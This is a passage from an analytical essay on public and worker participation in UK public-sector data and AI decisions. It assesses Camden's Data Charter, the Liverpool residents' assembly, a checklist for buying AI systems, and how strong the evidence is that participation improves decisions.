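But the argument from delay works better for some uses than others. It is strong for sorting consultation responses, where officials can check and correct the result. It is weaker where software helps decide whether somebody gets a benefit, because speed doesn't help people the system wrongly refuses. The plan's supporters also tend to treat adoption as an end in itself. Freeguard later cited a Department for Business and Trade evaluation of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which found some time savings but no increase in productivity. Some tasks took longer, and staff did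 others only because they had the tool. Newer assistants are much more capable, but a department can still use one to produce documents that nobody needs.

Critch and Luke (2025), in *A Critical Appraisal of Labour's AI Agenda*, blame slow adoption on shortages of computing power and skills, weak energy infrastructure and poor data, so public participation does not appear to be the main obstacle either. The innovation foundation Nesta built its own policymaking tool and concluded that government must fix the basics before it can get the full value of AI. It quoted a former government designer's slogan, "no innovation until everything works". Taken literally, that would rule out almost any new tool, including ones that might help fix the basics, so Freeguard's support for pilots is more sensible.

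### Six questions about a system somebody wants to sell

By November 2025 Freeguard had turned this approach into a checklist for politicians and officials, in The House's *How To Avoid Concreting Cowpats (And Other AI BS)*. To concrete a cowpat is to add AI to a bad process and so make the mess permanent. Freeguard suggests six questions:

- What kind of AI is it?
- What problem is it meant to solve, and will AI solve it?
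- Does it actually work?
- What data does it use, and what are the limits of that data?
- Who is accountable and responsible for it?
- What do the people affected think?

Freeguard writes that it is easy to see questions about AI as "technical or technocratic" when they are political. Freeguard adds five questions that the Labour politician Tony Benn used to ask the powerful, the last of which was "how can we get rid of you?"

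In July 2025, for example, the Home Office announced that it would use AI to estimate the age of asylum seekers who say they are children. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI Written Evidence* describes the expected technology as software trained on millions of images. On the question of what kind of AI is involved, this software analyses faces and has little in common with a chatbot.

Officials often have to judge the age of someone with no papers, and mistakes can put a child in adult accommodation or an adult among children. In 2024, three refugee organisations published a report on children whom the Home Office had wrongly treated as adults, so the current method is also unreliable. Software might judge age more accurately than an official who only glances at the person.

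Banks and online retailers already use similar technology, but their experience is weak evidence that it will work for asylum seekers. Suppose the software is usually right to within two years. That error does no harm in a shop, which can ask everyone who looks under 25 for identification. But an asylum seeker whom the software puts at 19 might be 17, and has no document to prove it. The Home Office would also need to know how many of the training images show teenagers from the countries that asylum seekers come from, including some exhausted by the journey. Freeguard notes that facial recognition makes errors with people who aren't white, partly because of who is missing from the data.

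For the process to be accountable, a young person would need to see the estimate, know how much weight an official gave it, and be able to challenge it before moving into adult accommodation.

Asking the people affected matters most when the Home Office sets the threshold. If it treats as adults only those whom the software puts above 22, it will misclassify few children but house more adults alongside them. A threshold of 18 does the reverse. Engineers can estimate how many mistakes of each kind to expect, but those estimates don't settle which kind is worse. Young refugees who have been through an age assessment and people who run children's homes can help judge that. In The House, Freeguard goes further than the earlier essay's call to listen and wants such people to help decide "whether" to use a system as well as how. Under the checklist, the Home Office would still only ask them what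 they think, and could set the threshold wherever it liked.

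## 2024 to 2026: examples of the public and workers taking part in decisions

Freeguard writes in *Public sector public engagement on data and AI* that whenever Connected by Data talks to public servants about involving the public, they soon ask who has already tried it and how. From 2024 to the spring of 2026, Freeguard worked on a project, funded by the Mohn Westlake Foundation, that tried to answer those questions.

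Connected by Data planned four kinds of work in *Giving communities a powerful say in public sector data and AI projects*: case studies, workshops where officials and outsiders would draft practical guidance, a network of people who run public engagement, and larger events. Freeguard led the network, which met 17 times between July 2024 and March 2026. Speakers described projects such as a Home Office dialogue on AI in policing and a game that let ten-year-olds explore questions about their health data.

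Good examples of participation were hard to find. In its *Annual Report 2024–25*, Connected by Data said that public bodies were interested but that practice was "immature", with a few standouts among local, regional and devolved governments.

About 70 people came to the project's "unconference" in London on 20 March 2025, where attendees set the agenda on the day. A similar number came to the closing conference in Manchester on 6 March 2026. According to Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2025–26*, they included civil servants, charity representatives, technologists, academics and some members of the public, and more than half of the conference's cost went on helping people attend. Both events probably attracted people who already favoured participation, so they were better suited to spreading methods than to winning over doubters.

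One of the workshops led to official guidance. In February 2025, Connected by Data and the Office for Statistics Regulation, which sets standards for official statistics, discussed how producers of statistics could involve the public. A toolkit for those producers followed that autumn, alongside the regulator's updated code of practice.

### Camden's homecare, estate budget and Data Charter

Freeguard's own case study is about Camden, a borough in central London. In *How can public bodies engage with the public during tech procurement?*, Freeguard describes three arrangements that give residents very different amounts of power.

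Camden was rethinking how it buys homecare, the help that carers give people in their own homes. An experiment called the Mission Incubator recommended that residents help set the strategy, score the bids and evaluate the supplier's performance. Scoring bids would give residents some say in who wins, whereas the oversight groups proposed in Tallinn could only advise and criticise. But Freeguard reports this as a recommendation, and it is unclear how much of it the council adopted. A later Camden Council cabinet report describes two years of trials with providers, care workers and people who use care, which is useful but different from helping to choose a supplier.

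Homecare is also an odd example for a case study about buying technology. A resident whose mother has had carers knows a good deal about what to ask of them, but may have no basis for choosing between two fraud-detection systems and would need the kind of preparation a deliberative panel gets.

A pilot lets residents of the Hillgrove Estate decide how to spend roughly £100,000 a year, about a quarter of spending on the estate. It gives them more power than anything else in the case study because they make the decision themselves, but it has nothing to do with data or AI.

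Camden Council's Data Charter, a set of principles for how the council collects, uses and shares data, fits Freeguard's subject much better. Nineteen residents drafted the charter over three Saturdays in September and October 2021, according to Involve, the charity that ran the first panel. A new panel of about 20 reviewed it in January 2023. According to the council's *Developing the Data Charter*, organisers matched both panels to the borough's population in the 2011 census, which was nearly twelve years old when the second panel met.

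The second panel added a principle that the council should explain its use of data clearly, and strengthened another about encouraging outside partners to sign up. Socitm's *Data charter and AI technologies* records that the council's 2021 case studies on data use drew little feedback, so the council already knew that publishing information was not enough. After the review, the council produced animated explainers and large-print and Easy Read versions of its material.

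The charter also affects how Camden introduces AI. In *Camden's Generative AI Pilot Programme*, the council commits to doing a data protection assessment and an AI risk assessment for every new tool or use, and it publishes both. The law already requires data protection assessments for risky uses of personal data, but councils don't have to publish them, so Camden's residents can see more than they otherwise would.

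It is less clear whether residents will get another panel. In *Camden updates Data Charter* (2023), the council announced that by May 2024 it would move from panels to "less formal engagement events" called Camden Talks in each of the borough's five neighbourhood areas. These could reach more people, but residents would have less time to question experts or negotiate with each other in an evening than at a three-day panel.

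The council made an exception for new technology. In *Our commitments to the Data Charter*, it promised to hold a residents' panel before deciding to introduce any technology or use of data that was new to the council. In the July 2023 announcement, it made a weaker promise to use either a panel or Camden Talks if a new technology would significantly alter frontline services. Camden has since begun exploring 75 uses of generative AI, including software that finds themes in consultation responses. Its description of the programme mentions only the panels of 2021 and 2023. If the council held no panel before starting, it broke the stronger promise. It may not have broken the weaker one, since many of the pilots help staff with writing and research.

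### The Liverpool assembly

The Liverpool City Region ran a larger exercise in March 2025. The Civic Data Cooperative, a local body that worked on the public use of data, brought together 59 residents for four full days to ask what "trustworthy and beneficial" data and AI innovation would look like. The regional government paid for the assembly and convened it with an NHS programme and a University of Liverpool research group, according to the Cooperative's *Liverpool City Region Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation* (2025). Public Digital's *Liverpool City Region Residents' Assembly* describes an event at which Freeguard discussed the assembly with its organiser, Emily Rempel.

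*Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation Evaluation* (Beckett and Fryer-Smith, 2025) is the best evidence about the assembly. Anna Beckett is also an associate of Connected by Data, so she is not a disinterested judge of whether participation works, although the organisation did not run the assembly and the evaluation contains plenty of criticism. The evaluators also advised the organisers during the event, for example to move people between tables after one group became uncomfortable. Beckett later told Freeguard's network that this approach is valuable but risks "marking your own homework".

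The Sortition Foundation wrote to 21,000 households and selected members from those who replied. The organisers largely met their targets for age, gender, ethnicity, disability and area, but had more trouble reaching people who knew nothing about AI. Only five people who had never heard of it replied, and four of them later declined. The sessions were on Thursdays and Fridays, which ruled out many people with jobs, though some took leave and the organisers paid everyone who attended.

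Members enjoyed the sessions and felt they had learned a lot. Of the 52 who answered a survey after the fourth day, 35 rated their knowledge of AI before the assembly as low or very low, and none rated it that way afterwards. But when the evaluators later asked members to explain what AI was, only about seven of 31 gave a reasonable definition. People can judge whether a hospital should share their records without being able to define AI, but the difference between these results is a reason not to rely on participants' own reports of what they learned.

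The evaluators also found problems with how the group reached its conclusions. Some facilitators ignored the guide, and some tables never finished the list of principles due on the third day. On the last day the members had about 80 draft principles. The chair cut these to 22 over lunch and the early afternoon, and some members did not understand how. The members then ranked the 22, and the organisers refined the results into 11 principles with further comments from residents and from the organisations that would sign.

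Several of the 11 principles largely restate existing duties, such as obeying the law. Another is that organisations should follow the "Five Safes", a standard checklist for giving researchers secure access to data, although the evaluators doubted that members had understood it well. Others would change what organisations do. Civic Data Cooperative's *Liverpool City Region Community Data and AI Charter guide for data professionals* (2025) sets out a mandatory public register of data and AI projects, a named person responsible for each project, and an independent review, at least every two years, of how signatories use the charter. The accompanying form includes questions about how people can contest a system's findings and whether they can refuse to take part.

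All three organisations that had convened the assembly signed letters of support, and a housing association and a technology company were also interested. Liam Robinson, the councillor responsible for innovation, said in the University of Liverpool's *First-of-its-kind AI Charter to drive responsible data sharing in Liverpool City Region* that the region had already begun to use the charter. However, the evaluators saw signs that some organisations might pick the parts they liked, and could not say who would check. They finished in July 2025, too early to find out whether the charter had changed or stopped any project.

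### Workers

Workers can have power that panel members lack. A panel usually ends when the organisers stop paying for it, while a union can keep negotiating for years and threaten to strike. Employers also need their staff to make a new system work.

Freeguard included workers in the aims of both large events. The invitation to the unconference, *Engaging people on data and AI*, was for people who wanted "public, community and worker voices" in decisions about technology. In *Reflections from the Unconference*, Heasman recalls leading a session there with union representatives and civil servants, who ended up discussing what makes work satisfying and which tasks people would therefore want AI to do. Freeguard points out in *Power and participation in public tech* that the 2026 conference took place at the Mechanics Institute in Manchester, the birthplace of the Trades Union Congress (TUC).

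Apart from this, Freeguard has written little specifically about workers, and mostly mentions them in lists alongside the public and civil society. The Camden case study focuses on residents, though a new contract would affect the carers who visit people's homes at least as directly.

Adam Cantwell-Corn did most of Connected by Data's work with unions. The clearest result is Welsh guidance on public bodies' use of AI, which sets standards for workers' rights and their say over the technology. According to Connected by Data's *Behind the scenes*, Cantwell-Corn contributed through a reference group run by TUC Cymru, the TUC's Welsh arm, and the Welsh Government formally adopted the guidance in December 2024. Connected by Data and TUC Cymru also wrote a toolkit on involving workers when public bodies buy AI, which Welsh councils planned to try. These are better examples of worker participation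 than any in Freeguard's own writing, and TUC Cymru and Cantwell-Corn should get the credit for them.

Union representatives can cite guidance in meetings with managers, but the guidance is not evidence that managers have since changed what software they buy or how they use it.

### Cost

Panels take a lot of work to run. The Liverpool team started in September 2024 and launched the charter in July 2025, and two people did most of the preparation. One unexpected absence strained the plans, and the evaluators thought a longer one might have prevented the assembly from going ahead as intended.

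Freeguard replies that some of the cost is an investment, because the council keeps the guidance it writes and the experience its staff gain. This is plausible, but Freeguard gives no figures for what Camden spent or saved. The experience is also easy to lose. The Civic Data Cooperative's funding was due to end in December 2025, and it describes its five years of work in the past tense in *Public Participation*. The Cooperative did publish the assembly's materials for others to reuse.

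In an August 2026 post, *Rewiring the State for public voice*, Tennison suggests that central government could provide tested workshop plans, digital platforms and databases of people willing to take part, so that each public body would not have to start from nothing. That would reduce the cost of organising a panel, though officials would still need the skill and confidence to answer difficult questions in person.

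Some critics object more to the delay than to the cost. They think the state earns trust by delivering things, and that consultation helps small groups block homes and data centres. Tennison replies that delivery often goes wrong, and that a public body with good relationships will find out sooner and recover faster. This is a good answer for a benefits system, where officials need to hear about errors, but it is less persuasive to a family waiting for a home that the neighbours oppose.

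### The people who stay away

Beckett told Freeguard's network in October 2025 that recent evaluations had found few AI sceptics among participants. According to Connected by Data's *Data and AI Public Engagement Community of Practice*, a June 2026 summary of the network's meetings, sceptics either do not engage or drop out.

In Liverpool, the gap between assembly members and the public was large. Before the assembly, 36 members rated AI's overall effect on society from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), and only one chose a number from 0 to 3. In a national survey from August 2023, 14% of people did, which would be about five in a group of 36. By the end of the assembly, three of 45 members chose 0 to 3, and the number choosing 8 or more had risen from 10 to 28.

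Members may have come to like AI more partly because they understood it better, but the programme also favoured AI. The first day concentrated on benefits, with speakers from the organisations that wanted to use the data. The second day was supposed to balance the first, but only half the tables discussed harms in any depth, and at least one facilitator encouraged a table to be positive. By the time the organisers added a session on risks, many members had made up their minds.

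The organisers tried to compensate for the gaps in recruitment by over-recruiting people who knew little about AI or were unsure about its effects, and by using quotations from earlier events to introduce missing views. But people who are unsure about AI can't stand in for people who oppose it. The assembly's question may also have put opponents off, since it asked what good AI innovation looks like and assumed that the region should have some.

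Connected by Data acknowledges that a significant proportion of people avoid AI because they object to it so strongly, and that many of them are taking a political stand. Tennison proposes combining methods. For the government's digital ID plans, a panel of 120 people ran alongside a formal consultation and separate discussions with groups that the scheme might affect most. This gives opponents other ways to be heard, but the panel still deliberates without them, and ministers may well quote it as the voice of the public.

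### Tokenism and the freedom to ignore results

At the end of July 2026, the cabinet agreed to replace "consultation by default" with new forms of public participation, and to consider revoking legal duties to consult that had become "performative". Connected by Data had been asking for something close to this. Tennison welcomed the decision but warned that participation can be just as performative. She also warned that if ministers repeal the old duties without creating new ones, governments will hear mainly from well-funded lobbyists.

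People can already challenge a bad consultation in court using the Gunning principles, which require a public body to consult while its plans are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow them adequate time, and conscientiously take the responses into account. Tennison wants an equivalent standard for panels and a published independent evaluation of each exercise. The requirement to consult early would do most to prevent tokenism because, as with Horizon, outsiders have little influence once a public body has signed the contract.

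Officials could meet all of these conditions and still reject a recommendation. In Liverpool, the charter's signatories have to hold themselves and each other to account. One member told the evaluators that the charter would be unenforceable because it lacked tangible targets. People in Freeguard's network, who run such exercises professionally, repeatedly asked how to get decision-makers to honour the results. The June 2026 summary lists this question but does not settle it.

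### Did anyone make a better decision?

In the *Annual Report 2025–26*, Freeguard says it is "obvious" how engagement in the projects presented to the network has provided insight, built trust and "ultimately led to better policies and outcomes". The evidence that it led to better policies and outcomes is much weaker than "obvious" suggests.

There is good evidence that participants valued the experience. All 52 people who answered the Liverpool survey said they felt comfortable expressing their views, and all who completed the final survey said they would do something similar again. One said the assembly had helped them get a job in AI. A member of Camden's panel said they trusted the council more. These people had agreed to take part and mostly stayed to the end, so their answers show that the organisers treated them well, but not how other residents felt or whether the councils made better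 decisions.

Connected by Data's strongest evidence of influence comes from schools. In autumn 2025 it gave teachers a "workshop in a box", which more than 1,000 students in 23 schools and other settings used to discuss generative AI. The Department for Education, which had helped fund the workshops, published updated safety standards for AI products in January 2026. Fay Skevington, its head of AI alignment for education, said the students' views had "directly informed" the standards. Emma Darcy, head of technology at one participating school, told the Manchester conference that the discussions had changed how the school used AI.

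That testimony comes from an official who made the decision, so it is stronger evidence than there is for Camden or Liverpool. It still doesn't show that the standards are better than what the department would have written without the students. To find out, someone would have to identify which requirements came from the students and check whether those requirements prevented any harm.

Freeguard is more careful in the Camden case study, where decisions made with residents "are seen as reflecting the priorities of the public" and participation is "seen as" improving community relations. Freeguard does not say who sees them that way. If this is mainly the view of the officials who arranged the participation, the council could ask other residents whether they agree, or compare complaints about services it designed with residents and services it designed without them.

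The Liverpool evaluators suggested that the best measure of the charter might be the absence of data and AI uses that worry the public. But they also found that few people knew how local public bodies were using data, and people can't object to uses they don't know about. A complete public register would make that measure more useful. The evaluators proposed returning 12 to 18 months after their report, by January 2027, and the charter's independent review is due by the following summer.
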